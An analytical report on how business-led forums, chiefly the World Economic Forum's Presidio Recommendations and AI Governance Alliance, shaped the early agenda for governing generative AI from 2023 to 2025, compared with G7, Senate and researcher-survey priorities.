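# How business-led forums shaped the early agenda for governing generative AI, 2023 to 2025

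## What business-led forums are and how their influence can be judged

A business-led forum is a body that companies convene, fund or mainly staff, and that publishes shared positions on public policy. Some also admit governments, academics and charities. None can make law, but they produce reports, surveys, recommendations and pledges that officials can use or ignore.

Business-led forums turned to generative AI soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound, video or code in response to a request. Few governments had rules written for them at the time. Within fifteen months, the World Economic Forum (WEF), the Partnership on AI, the Frontier Model Forum and the companies that signed an accord on elections had all published recommendations, risk rankings or pledges on the subject.

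Three risks recur in the forums' publications. The first is false content, spread either without intent to deceive (misinformation) or in order to deceive (disinformation). The second is that jobs will be lost or changed. The third is frontier risk, which is severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of human control over the models. Governments later acted on all three, to very different degrees. It is hard to establish how much the forums influenced those actions, partly because the word "forum" covers bodies with little in common.

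### Five kinds of forum

The bodies that spoke for business on generative AI differ in who convenes them, who funds them, who takes part and what they produce. Officials often speak of "the private sector" as a single party with one view. *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, a policy brief from the NYU Center on International Cooperation on companies' role in AI governance, lists this as one of three flawed premises behind current arrangements.

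| Kind of forum | Who convenes | Who pays | Who sits | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General convenor: World Economic Forum | A Swiss foundation, since 1971 | Mostly large companies | Executives, ministers, heads of international organisations, academics, charities | Meetings, reports, surveys, rankings |
| Mixed research partnership: Partnership on AI | Large technology companies, in 2016 | Companies and charitable foundations | Companies, universities, civil society groups, media organisations | Guidance on AI practice |
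| Developers-only body: Frontier Model Forum | Four AI developers, in 2023 | Its member companies | Companies that build frontier models | Technical reports, shared safety practices |
| Business advisory groups: B7, B20, Business at OECD | National business federations | Federations and companies | Business representatives | Recommendations addressed to governments |
| Single-issue accord: the 2024 election accord | Technology companies | Each signatory, for itself | Signatories only | One text of voluntary commitments |

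The first two rows are multistakeholder bodies, which bring together some mix of companies, governments, academics and civil society groups, usually without a formal public mandate. A text from the Partnership on AI may reflect a compromise between companies and their critics. The Frontier Model Forum has no such critics among its members, who know the models better than anyone outside and also stand to gain or lose most from the rules.

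Unlike the other forums, the advisory groups have a recognised channel to governments. The B7 and B20 address the governments of the G7 and G20, two groups of large economies, and Business at OECD does the same at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Officials expect their papers and know when they will arrive, so contact is easy to prove. It is harder to prove that an idea originated with these groups, because they respond to an agenda that the host government has largely chosen. At the other extreme, an accord may have no staff or budget, and someone else has to check whether the companies that signed it kept their commitments.

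### Who pays for the World Economic Forum

The WEF is the largest of these bodies and has the widest reach. It had revenue of 468.5 million Swiss francs in the year to 30 June 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). Partnership and membership contributions supplied 286.7 million of that, or 61%. Event fees brought in 39.6 million, and restricted funds, which are donations tied to a purpose, brought in 61.1 million. Companies presumably pay some of those fees and donations too, so their total share of revenue is probably above 61%.

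Two years earlier, the same contributions came to 264.4 million of 411.1 million francs, or 64%. That financial year ended just as the WEF was launching its generative AI programme, the AI Governance Alliance. Since then, the corporate share has fallen slightly while the amount has grown. The number of partner companies has also grown, from 925 in mid-2025 to a record 973 a year later, according to the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026).

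The WEF's board includes both leaders of companies that pay the WEF and senior public officials. In 2025 the trustees included the heads of BlackRock, Salesforce and Accenture, as well as those of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the World Trade Organization and the European Central Bank. One of these trustees, Christine Lagarde, will leave the European Central Bank in February 2027 to lead the WEF, according to *EZB-Präsidentin Christine Lagarde ist neue WEF-Chefin* (2026), an article in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz.

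The accounts show that the WEF depends on companies choosing each year to keep paying, but they don't prove that these companies write its publications. The WEF states in its publications that the findings do not necessarily represent the views of its members and partners, and it describes itself as independent and impartial. *Das Weltwirtschaftsforum*, a dossier the Austrian Parliament produced for legislators, notes that critics on many sides question that impartiality because about 1,000 companies finance the organisation.

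### Influence without a mandate

The closest study of how a body with no legal powers gets others to act is *Discreet Power*, Garsten and Sörbom's ethnography of the WEF. It draws on four years of intermittent fieldwork around the organisation, including three consecutive annual meetings in Davos from 2011 to 2013. The WEF often refused the researchers entry, so they spent much of their time in hotel lobbies and cafés, talking to anyone who was willing.

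Garsten and Sörbom start from the fact that no states founded the World Economic Forum (WEF), nobody elects it, and it has no members it can bind. It can therefore act only by persuading other people to take up an issue as the WEF has defined it and carry it back to their own ministry or company. Much of this persuasion comes from how it selects guests. Staff may spend a year vetting a possible guest, the invitation lapses and has to be earned again, and guests who feel chosen have a reason to stay useful. Garsten and Sörbom call the result "discretionary governance", influence that an organisation exercises by its own judgement and outside the usual democratic checks. They also call the WEF's authority fragile, since it lasts only as long as others recognise it.

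In one study's sample of participants at WEF meetings from 2011 to 2013, 41% came from business, 16% were senior public officials, 16% represented non-governmental organisations and 13% were academics. The head of an association of about 200 companies told the researchers that the WEF is "not a locus for decision making; it is an idea distributor".

The same fieldwork gives a reason not to assume that the distribution works. An academic who had attended the WEF's yearly gathering of experts for five years said that he never knew what, if anything, it achieved. Garsten and Sörbom explain convincingly how the WEF tries to influence people, but they did not set out to measure how often a government changed course as a result, and their observations predate ChatGPT by a decade.

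### Setting the agenda and framing the problem

If an "idea distributor" has power, it has it early in policymaking, through agenda-setting and framing. Agenda-setting is influence over which problems policymakers take up, and in what order, before anyone drafts a rule. Framing is the choice of what to call a problem, what to name as its cause and what kind of remedy to treat as fitting. The two often occur together, but a forum may fail to put a subject on the agenda and still supply the vocabulary people use to discuss it.

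The "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is an example of framing. Klaus Schwab, the business professor who founded the WEF, popularised the phrase in 2016 to describe a wave of change that included AI and biotechnology. Calmettes and Pfister (2025), in *Constructing business authority in global governance*, break his case into three linked claims: that the new technologies will inevitably spread, that they will inevitably disrupt the world, and that governance must adapt by giving technology leaders a central place. If the spread is inevitable, nobody need ask whether the technology's owners are steering it, and if disruption is inevitable, there is less point in regulation meant to reduce it. Economists of innovation dispute that a fourth revolution is happening, but the term appeared in documents of the United Nations, the World Trade Organization and the BRICS group of emerging economies.

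Calmettes and Pfister also describe a less visible form of influence. The WEF surveys business executives in some 140 countries about economic conditions and uses the answers in its competitiveness rankings. Governments and international bodies, including the European Commission, have drawn on those rankings in their own papers and indices, where the executives' opinions look like neutral measurements.

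### Expertise or displacement

People disagree about whether this is a bad thing. The argument for involving companies is that they have knowledge regulators lack. Industry developed nearly 90% of the world's notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% a year earlier, according to figures cited in a brief from the NYU Center on International Cooperation. The people with authority to write rules and the people able to build the systems work in different organisations, and no stable arrangement connects them. A ministry that consults nobody in the companies will regulate something it has not seen. The brief still holds that existing forms of participation are less transparent than oversight requires, and it does not argue for deferring to companies.

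The case against business-led forums is that expertise alone does not entitle anyone to lead. Calmettes and Pfister argue that companies' money, skills and data give them authority only when others accept that they act for the public good, and that forums such as the WEF help to create this acceptance. Their main example is the UN Global Compact, a corporate responsibility scheme that Secretary-General Kofi Annan proposed at Davos in 1999. They say it helped to replace an older practice, in which UN bodies consulted governments and civil society, with one that chooses "stakeholders" around companies' projects, so that workers and local communities give feedback on plans that others have made.

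The two positions are partly compatible. A company engineer can tell a ministry something true and useful about a model and, in the same meeting, steer it towards the remedy that costs the company least. Which position fits better depends on whether officials can get that knowledge elsewhere. Forums mostly add information where a university or a public laboratory can check what companies say, but where nobody can, officials take the companies' framing along with the facts. A charge of displacement requires evidence that public bodies would otherwise have chosen a different policy. Calmettes and Pfister show this less convincingly than they show that those bodies borrowed the WEF's terms and rankings.

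Wei and colleagues, in an interview study of industry influence on AI policy, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest because industry influenced the policymakers. Capture therefore requires both industry influence and a resulting harm to the public interest. If developers convince a regulator that cropping an image removes a proposed watermark, and the regulator replaces it with a better one, industry has influenced the rule but the public has gained, so this is not capture. Nor is it capture when a ministry writes a useless rule without industry influence, even though the public loses. The definition is hard to apply because it requires a judgment about what the public interest was, and reasonable people disagree about that for a technology this new. Influence is easier to investigate, and it has to be investigated first.

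### Five tests of influence

An invented case shows what to look for when judging a forum's influence. In March, a forum called the Lakeside Group recommends that AI companies keep a "refusal ledger", a record of every request their systems refuse. In October, a ministry publishes a draft law that requires a refusal ledger. Did the Lakeside Group shape the draft law?

- **Timing.** The forum published seven months before the ministry. Had it published in November, it could still have lobbied in private, but its report could not be the source.
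- **Match of wording.** "Refusal ledger" is an odd phrase, and two groups are unlikely to coin it separately. If both texts had merely asked for "transparency", the match would be worthless.
- **Absence of an earlier source.** A search turns up a university paper from the previous year with the same phrase in its title. Forum and ministry may both have read it. Without such a paper, the forum becomes the likeliest origin.
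- **A traceable route.** The ministry's notes on the draft cite the Lakeside Group, or minutes place one of its officials in the group's drafting meetings.
- **Movement away from the government's prior position.** In January the ministry had proposed licences for large AI systems. The October draft contains the ledger and no licences. If the ministry had already favoured record-keeping in January, the forum only agreed with it.

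Timing alone proves very little about a forum's influence, although it is the test people usually try first. A ministry may settle a policy in spring but not publish it until autumn, because it has to consult, take legal advice and clear the text with other departments. By then, a forum that needed only six weeks may already have published. Officials also sit in many of these forums and talk about what they are planning, so a forum may publish the government's idea before the government does. Forums and governments were also reacting to the same product at the same time, so they could have reached similar ideas independently.

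A forum's influence is also harder to judge when it publishes many sensible recommendations, because some will probably match later laws even if the forum had no effect on them. The WEF's Presidio Recommendations of June 2023, for example, number thirty. If each of thirty general proposals had an independent one-in-ten chance of appearing in some later AI law for unrelated reasons, about three would match on average, and the probability of at least one match would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or roughly 96%.

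Movement is the strongest evidence of influence because it bears on what the government would have done otherwise. It is still not conclusive, since an election or a rival lobby could also have led the government to drop the licences. A route helps to tell these explanations apart, but discreet organisations leave routes out of the record. Many WEF sessions run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. A missing route is therefore weaker evidence against influence at Davos than it would be for the B20, which sends its papers to governments openly.

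Influence is hardest to detect when it stops a proposal from appearing at all. If the Lakeside Group had talked the ministry out of licences before January, no published document would mention them, and there would be no borrowed wording to compare. An investigator would need a draft or a witness from inside the ministry to confirm or dismiss the suspicion.

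## The World Economic Forum's first recommendations, April 2023 to January 2024

The WEF held its first summit on generative AI from 26 to 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. More than 100 people met at its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in the Presidio in San Francisco. AI Commons, a non-profit network of AI practitioners, academics and charities, co-hosted the event. Its short account, *Responsible Generative AI Leadership Summit*, calls the event a "cross industry/academic bilateral summit".

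The World Economic Forum published a first list of proposals on 1 May in a press release, *Breaking Down Barriers* (2023). The list included labels showing where content came from, audits, wider sharing of data and computing power, and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The WEF published the full text, *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (2023), on 14 June. It has 30 recommendations: sixteen on development and release, five on open innovation and international collaboration, and nine on social progress. Four WEF employees wrote it from the summit's panels and working sessions. The WEF says the participants reached consensus on "critical areas" but does not name who proposed or opposed any recommendation.

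### Who took part

The document lists 93 contributors besides its authors, steering committee and four co-chairs. Companies and investors employed 52 of them, or 56%. Another 15 worked at universities or research institutes, 12 at non-profit or professional bodies, 9 for governments or intergovernmental bodies, and 5 at the WEF itself. A few could be classified differently, such as a co-founder of Stability AI who also had a post at Harvard, but business would still have a majority. The business share was well above the 41% in the sample of participants at WEF meetings from 2011 to 2013.

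Three of the nine officials came from Singapore, including its minister of communications. The United States had one adviser from the Department of Homeland Security and one data officer from the State Department. The list included people from Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Apple, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic, or any trade union or news publisher.

The steering committee had eight members. Esteban Arcaute, Mona Diab and Yann LeCun worked at Meta, Pilar Manchón and Peter Norvig at Google, and Hiroaki Kitano at Sony. The other two were academics, Michael Kearns of the University of Pennsylvania and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks but disagreed publicly about the dangers of AI. In March, Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and LeCun opposed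 the pause. If the committee had to agree on the text, its members could say little about whether AI might escape human control.

### The thirty items and the three risks

Only seven of the 30 items deal directly with misinformation and disinformation, jobs or frontier risk. In the table, an item is direct if it addresses the risk itself or proposes a remedy that fits it closely, and indirect if it has a broader purpose but would probably help.

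| Risk | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| False or deceptive content | 10: document how content was made; 11: tell people when they are dealing with a machine | 2: public awareness; 23: AI literacy; 24: critical thinking |
| Jobs | 22: support affected workers; 25: support roles that change | 16: update copyright law |
| Frontier risk | 3: align models with human values; 13: independent review; 21: a global governance initiative | 4: representative feedback; 5: testing; 6: red teams; 7: responsible release; 9: traceability and audits; 14: measurement; 15: supervised test environments |
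| None of the three | 1, 8, 12, 17 to 20, 26 to 30 | |

Six of the twelve items in the last row are recommendations to share research, data, models or computing power more widely. That is almost as many as deal directly with the three risks combined.

The count overstates how much the recommendations address frontier risk. Under item 3, developers would join discussions about values. Item 21 asks policymakers to "consider devoting efforts" to a global initiative that would promote understanding, inclusion, access to infrastructure and consistent national responses. Neither item mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The words "misinformation", "disinformation", "extinction", "existential" and "catastrophe" do not appear in the document, which refers instead to "unforeseen outcomes", "potential risks" and "negative impacts".

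The WEF's leaders knew about the concerns they left out. Two weeks before the WEF published its recommendations, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Cathy Li, the WEF's head of AI and the first-named author of the recommendations, also wrote an article with Jurgens around the time of publication. *We must come together to ensure an AI future that works* listed job displacement, malicious exploitation and misalignment with human values as risks, and mentioned fears that technology will become uncontrollable. The recommendations' milder wording was therefore probably a choice, or a compromise to reach consensus.

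The two items on deception are more concrete. Item 10 makes companies responsible for tracing how AI-generated content was made and documenting its provenance. Item 11 suggests watermarks, or marks built into the output, as one way to show that a machine produced it. Both remedies apply where content is made and place no duty on the social media platforms that spread it. They also would not stop someone from deceiving people with a tool that adds no watermark.

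Item 22 recommends training and guidance for workers, with their "active participation" throughout the process. This is the only part of the document that gives workers a say in how the change happens. The document does not use the word "job" or mention pay, redundancy or collective bargaining.

### Item 13 and the question of licences

Item 13 would have limited developers' freedom more than any other recommendation. It calls for policymakers and businesses to create a step-by-step review for AI models and products, similar to the checks in clinical trials or car manufacturing. The review would begin before a product's release and continue afterwards. An independent auditor or international agency would oversee it, and a certification or licensing system "could be used" to limit risks.

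Item 13 leaves open the choice between certification and licensing, though licensing is much stronger. A certificate states that a product met some standard, and a company can often sell without one. A licence is permission from a public authority, and without it the activity is illegal. The item also does not specify which models the review would cover, who would issue a licence or what would happen to a model that failed. Licensing is the strongest measure in the document, but it is also the most tentative. Item 13 uses "should" for having an overseer and only "could" for licensing.

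Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already proposed licensing to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May. Nine days later, Microsoft called for licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that train and run them, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023). The WEF's press release of 1 May mentioned audits but neither licences nor an international agency. The drafters may have added both after the summit, when the subject was in the news. But the press release listed only some of the proposals, so participants may also have discussed licences in April.

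At the same hearing as Altman, IBM's chief privacy officer, Montgomery (2023), argued instead for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular high-risk uses, such as law enforcement and credit decisions. IBM researcher Francesca Rossi was one of the summit's four co-chairs. Item 13 therefore kept open an option that the companies at the summit disagreed about.

### The AI Governance Alliance

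On 15 June 2023, the day after publishing the recommendations, the WEF launched the AI Governance Alliance to develop them. In its announcement, the World Economic Forum (2023) quoted four outside supporters, all executives of large technology companies: Brad Smith of Microsoft, Kent Walker of Google, Nick Clegg of Meta and Gary Cohn of IBM. They praised collaboration with governments and civil society, but none named a rule that their company would accept. Clegg argued that new technologies should develop "openly, not just behind-closed-doors in Silicon Valley", an argument that also supported Meta's policy of releasing models for others to download.

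The alliance had three workstreams, each with a company as "knowledge partner". IBM Consulting helped lead the groups on safe systems and on business applications, and Accenture helped lead the group on governance and regulation. Both firms sell advice to organisations adopting AI, so they had a commercial interest in guidance that large organisations would want help following.

By January 2024 the alliance had more than 250 members from over 200 organisations, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Briefing Paper Series* (2024). The alliance's steering committee had 17 members: eleven from companies, three government ministers and three academics. The ministers came from Rwanda, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates; the summit's committee had included no government members. No civil society group had a seat, and neither Bengio nor LeCun was a member. OpenAI, which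 had not been on the Presidio list, was now represented on the committee by its vice-president for global affairs.

The company members disagreed about regulation. Smith (2023) told the US Senate in September that Microsoft supported a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, told the World Economic Forum's (2023) podcast Radio Davos that his "biggest fear" was regulation that would stop progress. Ng wanted regulators to check medical devices, self-driving cars and loan decisions that use AI, but not the underlying technology.

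### The November summit

More than 200 people attended the alliance's AI Governance Summit in San Francisco from 13 to 15 November 2023, two weeks after the British government's summit on AI safety. The invitation, the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Summit* (2023), listed "value discrepancies", misuse, job displacement and economic disruption as risks. Shine and Charlton's *The AI Governance Summit* (2023) reported that the programme also had sessions on the future workforce and synthetic media. In another article before the event, the World Economic Forum's *Responsible AI governance can be achieved through multistakeholder collaboration*, the organisers promised work on "frontier guardrails" for more powerful systems.

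The official conclusions covered few of these subjects. The World Economic Forum's *Global Leaders Advance Responsible AI Development at Governance Summit* (2023) lists four takeaways, none of which mentions jobs or false content. Two concern access to data, cloud services, computing power and training. The third calls for adaptive regulation and common standards, and the fourth covers open-source models, including their "benefits and downsides for frontier model safety".

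*The future of the world is intelligent* (2023), a participant's commentary for the US think tank Brookings, reports a call to shift the narrative from the challenges of generative AI to its benefits. Speakers in one session wanted to regulate applications instead of the technology and compared AI to electricity, as Ng did on the podcast. The session also touched on biosecurity and cyber threats. Sara Hooker, who led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, said on the same podcast that the existential threat was "less interesting" to her than the ways current models already fail.

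These accounts suggest that the idea of controlling how AI is used, which IBM had presented to the Senate in May, had strong support at the summit, though they don't establish what most of the 200 participants thought. On that view, it makes little sense to require a licence to build a powerful model, because the model has no particular use until somebody adapts it.

### How the Presidio AI Framework works

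The alliance released its first three papers at Davos on 18 January 2024. One of them, the World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024), turns the technical side of the recommendations into a guide for companies. Three WEF staff and seven IBM employees head its list of contributors. A larger working group reviewed the drafts. Its members came from companies, universities and two organisations concerned with AI safety, the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

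The framework divides responsibility among four kinds of people or organisations. A model creator designs, trains and releases a foundation model, a general model that others can adapt to many tasks. A model adapter tailors it to one task. A model user uses it directly through the creator's interface, and an application user uses it inside another product. For example, if a bank turned a foundation model into an assistant for customers, the bank would be the adapter and its customers would be the application users.

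The model then passes through a series of phases. For three of them the framework highlights a pair of safeguards, or "guardrails".

1. **Data management.** The creator records what kinds of data it uses, such as public, copyrighted or private material, and considers the legal consequences.
2. **Building.** The creator designs, trains and tests the model, then audits and approves it internally. One safeguard is red teaming. The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the creator uses the predictions to train the first model towards answers that people prefer.
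3. **Release.** The creator chooses one of five levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. It documents how it made the model and what the limits are, and it restricts harmful uses through contract terms, filters and monitoring.
4. **Adaptation.** The adapter assesses the risks of its intended use, selects a model and fits it to the task. It watches for drift, which is a gradual change in the quality of the output, and decides whether to add watermarks.
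5. **Integration and use.** The adapter builds the model into an application. The framework names no safeguards of its own for this phase, because particular applications are outside its scope.

At the release phase, keeping a model closed leaves its creator in control but prevents outsiders from inspecting it. A fully open model is the easiest to audit and improve, but it is also the easiest to misuse, and its creator can no longer withdraw it or fix every copy. The framework describes these trade-offs but does not recommend a level of openness for any class of model.

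Its main principle is "shift left", a phrase from software engineering for moving checks to an earlier stage. If a person demands that a company delete their personal data from a finished model, the model's creator may have to retrain it at great cost, and anyone adapting the model may struggle to keep the data out of its answers. Removing the data before training avoids both problems. The principle puts much of the work on model creators, so it serves companies that buy models and want safeguards already in place, not just the largest developers.

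The framework gives little guidance on frontier risk. It mentions biologically harmful compounds in a list of possible misuses, alongside plagiarism, deepfakes and misinformation. But its list of what red teams should test for includes bypassed safeguards, invented facts, leaked personal information and toxic content, and omits biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also sets no level of danger at which a creator should withhold a model.

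### What survived from the thirty items

Li writes in *AI Governance Alliance unveils inaugural report on equitable AI strategies* that the alliance was "born from the Presidio Recommendations", so comparing the two texts is fair. Most of the technical items survived in some form, several with weaker demands.

| June 2023 recommendation | January 2024 framework |
|---|---|
| 1: shared terminology | Kept as an aim; the series also has a glossary |
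| 3 and 4: alignment with human values | Narrowed mainly to training on human ratings |
| 6: diverse red teams | Red teaming kept, diversity of the team dropped |
| 7: responsible release | Expanded into five levels of access |
| 9: traceability | Kept as documentation of data and decisions |
| 10: provenance of content | Watermarking, where the company judges it suitable |
| 11: disclosure of machines | No equivalent duty |
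| 13: independent review | External auditors who certify models; no international agency |
| 13: licensing by an authority | Absent |

The framework does use the word "licences", but for responsible AI licences, which are contract terms that a model's owner sets for its users. These licences let a company decide what its customers may do with a model, whereas under item 13 a public authority might have decided whether the company could release it.

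The items on jobs went into a companion paper, the World Economic Forum's *Unlocking Value from Generative AI* (2024), which IBM Consulting also helped to produce. It is franker than the recommendations, warning that job displacement could worsen inequality and that clerical work, often done by women, is the most exposed. It recommends retraining, career planning and involving human resources staff early. The "active participation" of workers from item 22 becomes an invitation to employees to suggest uses for AI. The paper does use the word "misinformation", but mainly for accidental model errors that could damage a company's reputation, and it gives little attention to deliberate deception by outsiders.

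The remaining paper, the World Economic Forum's *Generative AI Governance* (2024), did discuss the danger of extinction. A table presents the argument that humans could irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems alongside the objection that such risks are speculative and draw attention from present harms. The paper takes neither side and proposes no policy to address the danger. Its working group included Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation had published the extinction statement, so the alliance had not excluded people who held that view.

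It is harder to establish why licensing disappeared. Neither the framework nor the governance paper discusses licensing developers. The simplest explanation for the framework's omission is that it is a technical guide that excludes government regulation and refers readers to the governance paper. The governance paper compares regulatory approaches around the world, but it recommends international coordination, compatible standards and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

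IBM's preferences are another possible explanation. Its staff helped write the framework, which credits Montgomery among others from the company. An IBM official later said in the Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune (2025) that the company supported open innovation, "not an AI licensing regime". But this was fifteen months after the framework, and IBM's influence would not easily explain the governance paper, for which Accenture was the partner and IBM and Microsoft each had one person in the working group. The alliance may have dropped licensing because its members, whose views differed as much as Smith's and Ng's, could not agree on it. Only a draft or a participant's account could show whether anyone argued for licensing and lost.

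## What governments and AI researchers feared in 2023

The WEF's choice of subjects in June 2023 is evidence of a business agenda only if others had different priorities at the time. The G7 governments recorded their worries in a questionnaire that summer, and 2,778 AI researchers did so in an October survey. US Senate hearings show what witnesses told legislators, and two open letters show what the most worried researchers wanted.

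### The G7 questionnaire

When the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, they asked for a quick review of the opportunities and risks of generative AI and chose topics for discussion. The OECD's *Generative AI Issues* lists governance, intellectual property, transparency, responsible use and disinformation (including manipulation of information from abroad), but not jobs.

G7 members then answered a questionnaire. The OECD drafted a report on the results in July and August and published it on 7 September as *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). The OECD calls the answers a snapshot of the first half of the year. There were also very few respondents, since the G7 has seven member countries, with the European Union taking part as well.

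Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, told parliamentarians on 25 October that disinformation worried the G7 ministers most and that privacy came third (openparliament.ca, 2023). In further remarks on openparliament.ca, he also named copyright and exaggerated bias among the top risks. His ranking is probably reliable, because a privacy commissioner had no reason to place another subject above privacy.

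The G7 (2023) digital ministers endorsed the report on the day it appeared. Their statement gives transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety as examples of key concerns. Labour is not among them, although productivity gains appear among the opportunities. This may simply reflect the topics the leaders chose in May. The OECD's own *Initial policy considerations for generative artificial intelligence*, published in the same month as the report, does discuss how the technology could affect labour markets on a large scale.

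The ministers' plans did not follow the ranking closely. The ministers listed ten possible principles for organisations that develop advanced AI. Six cover testing, security, reporting and risk management, one covers watermarks and other ways for users to recognise AI-generated content, and none mentions employment. The principles led to the G7 code of conduct of October 2023. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe the OECD report as the background analysis in the same policy package. A code for developers can do little about people who spread falsehoods, which may explain why so little of the code addressed the governments' greatest worry.

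Governments also had very different plans for regulating generative AI. *Generative AI* (Malgieri and Kamath, 2023), a report for a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators, companies and universities, compares them. China's binding rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. The European Union was negotiating duties for the providers of general-purpose models. Japan planned no statute on generative AI, and the United States relied mostly on voluntary measures and on rules for its own agencies. These starting positions are the baseline for the test of movement. Japan, for example, already favoured voluntary measures, so its continued support for them would not count as movement.

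### What witnesses told the US Senate

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, where 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages from the hearings into recurring themes. This method can identify shared ideas, but it does not measure how common they were or rank the dangers raised. The hearing titles offer a rough guide to the senators' priorities. One hearing was about election deepfakes and another about the future of journalism, but none was about employment in general.

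Leach found three ideas in the statements of industry witnesses and senators: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies must lead because their technology carries American values. Leach's evidence is most persuasive on benefits. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help with problems such as curing cancer, but that its current systems could not do this. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Blumenthal also doubted that a pause in AI development would ever happen, and compared the industry to a gold rush.

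It is less clear that senators took these ideas from the industry. Leach compares a remark by William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle" with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Dally's testimony cannot be the source, and the phrase is too common to trace to anyone. Leach also writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but the study's appendix lists eight of the 21 witnesses as wholly in that industry, three as partly in it and two as formerly in it.

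A belief that AI is inevitable did not rule out strong regulation either, since Altman and Smith both supported licences at these hearings. The hearings matter most to the question of influence because they gave companies a direct route to legislators. Montgomery recommended "precision regulation" to senators in person a month before the WEF published its recommendations. If a senator later repeated an idea that also appeared in a forum's report, they might have heard it from a company first.

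### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the developers did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. As Leach notes, Bengio signed the letter, as did Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed.

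The letter covered all three of the risks that recur in the forums' publications: machines flooding information channels with propaganda, the automation of all jobs, and the loss of control of civilisation. It also called for new regulators, systems for watermarking and provenance, auditing and certification, and liability for harm. The letter appeared a month before the WEF's first summit on generative AI, so several of the WEF's recommendations, including those on provenance, watermarks and independent certification, had an earlier source. Legislators could have found them in the letter, which was the most widely reported AI document of the spring.

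The Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's organisation, published the extinction statement on 30 May. It said in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, and the heads of the three leading developers: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

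The proposed pause would have cost the leading developers money and perhaps let competitors catch up, whereas the extinction statement proposed no measures, so executives could sign it and keep training larger models. Their signatures are good evidence that they were willing to name the danger in public, but poor evidence of what regulation they would have accepted.

### The survey of AI authors

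Only people who agree with an open letter sign it. The best record of the wider field's views in 2023 is a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues for AI research, and reached 18,459 working email addresses. They received 2,778 replies between 11 and 24 October 2023, a response rate of 15%.

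A low response rate can skew a survey's results if worried people reply more often than others. To reduce this risk, Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague about its subject and offered everyone 50 dollars or an equal donation to charity. They checked for signs of bias and found none large enough to change the results much. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds research on the dangers of AI, paid for the survey.

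In one set of questions, 1,345 of the respondents said how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Five scenarios drew the most concern.

| Scenario | Share who saw "substantial" or "extreme" concern |
|---|---|
| Spread of false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| Manipulation of large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| Dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
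| Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations | 73% |
| Worse economic inequality | 71% |

AI researchers therefore ranked false content first, as the G7 governments had. The percentages do not show which scenario respondents thought would do the most damage. Respondents might have called a scenario concerning because it would be disastrous or because it was likely, and Grace and colleagues could not separate the two reasons. Deepfakes already existed in 2023, which probably helped put them first. Engineered viruses were only 13 points behind, and nearly three-quarters of respondents thought they deserved serious concern. Citing only the first line of the table could make frontier risk look like a minority worry.

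### How likely the authors thought extinction was

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They worded the question three ways and showed each respondent at most one version.

| What would cause it | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
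| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. A broader question, which 2,704 people answered, was about the long-run effects of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was again 5%. But 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

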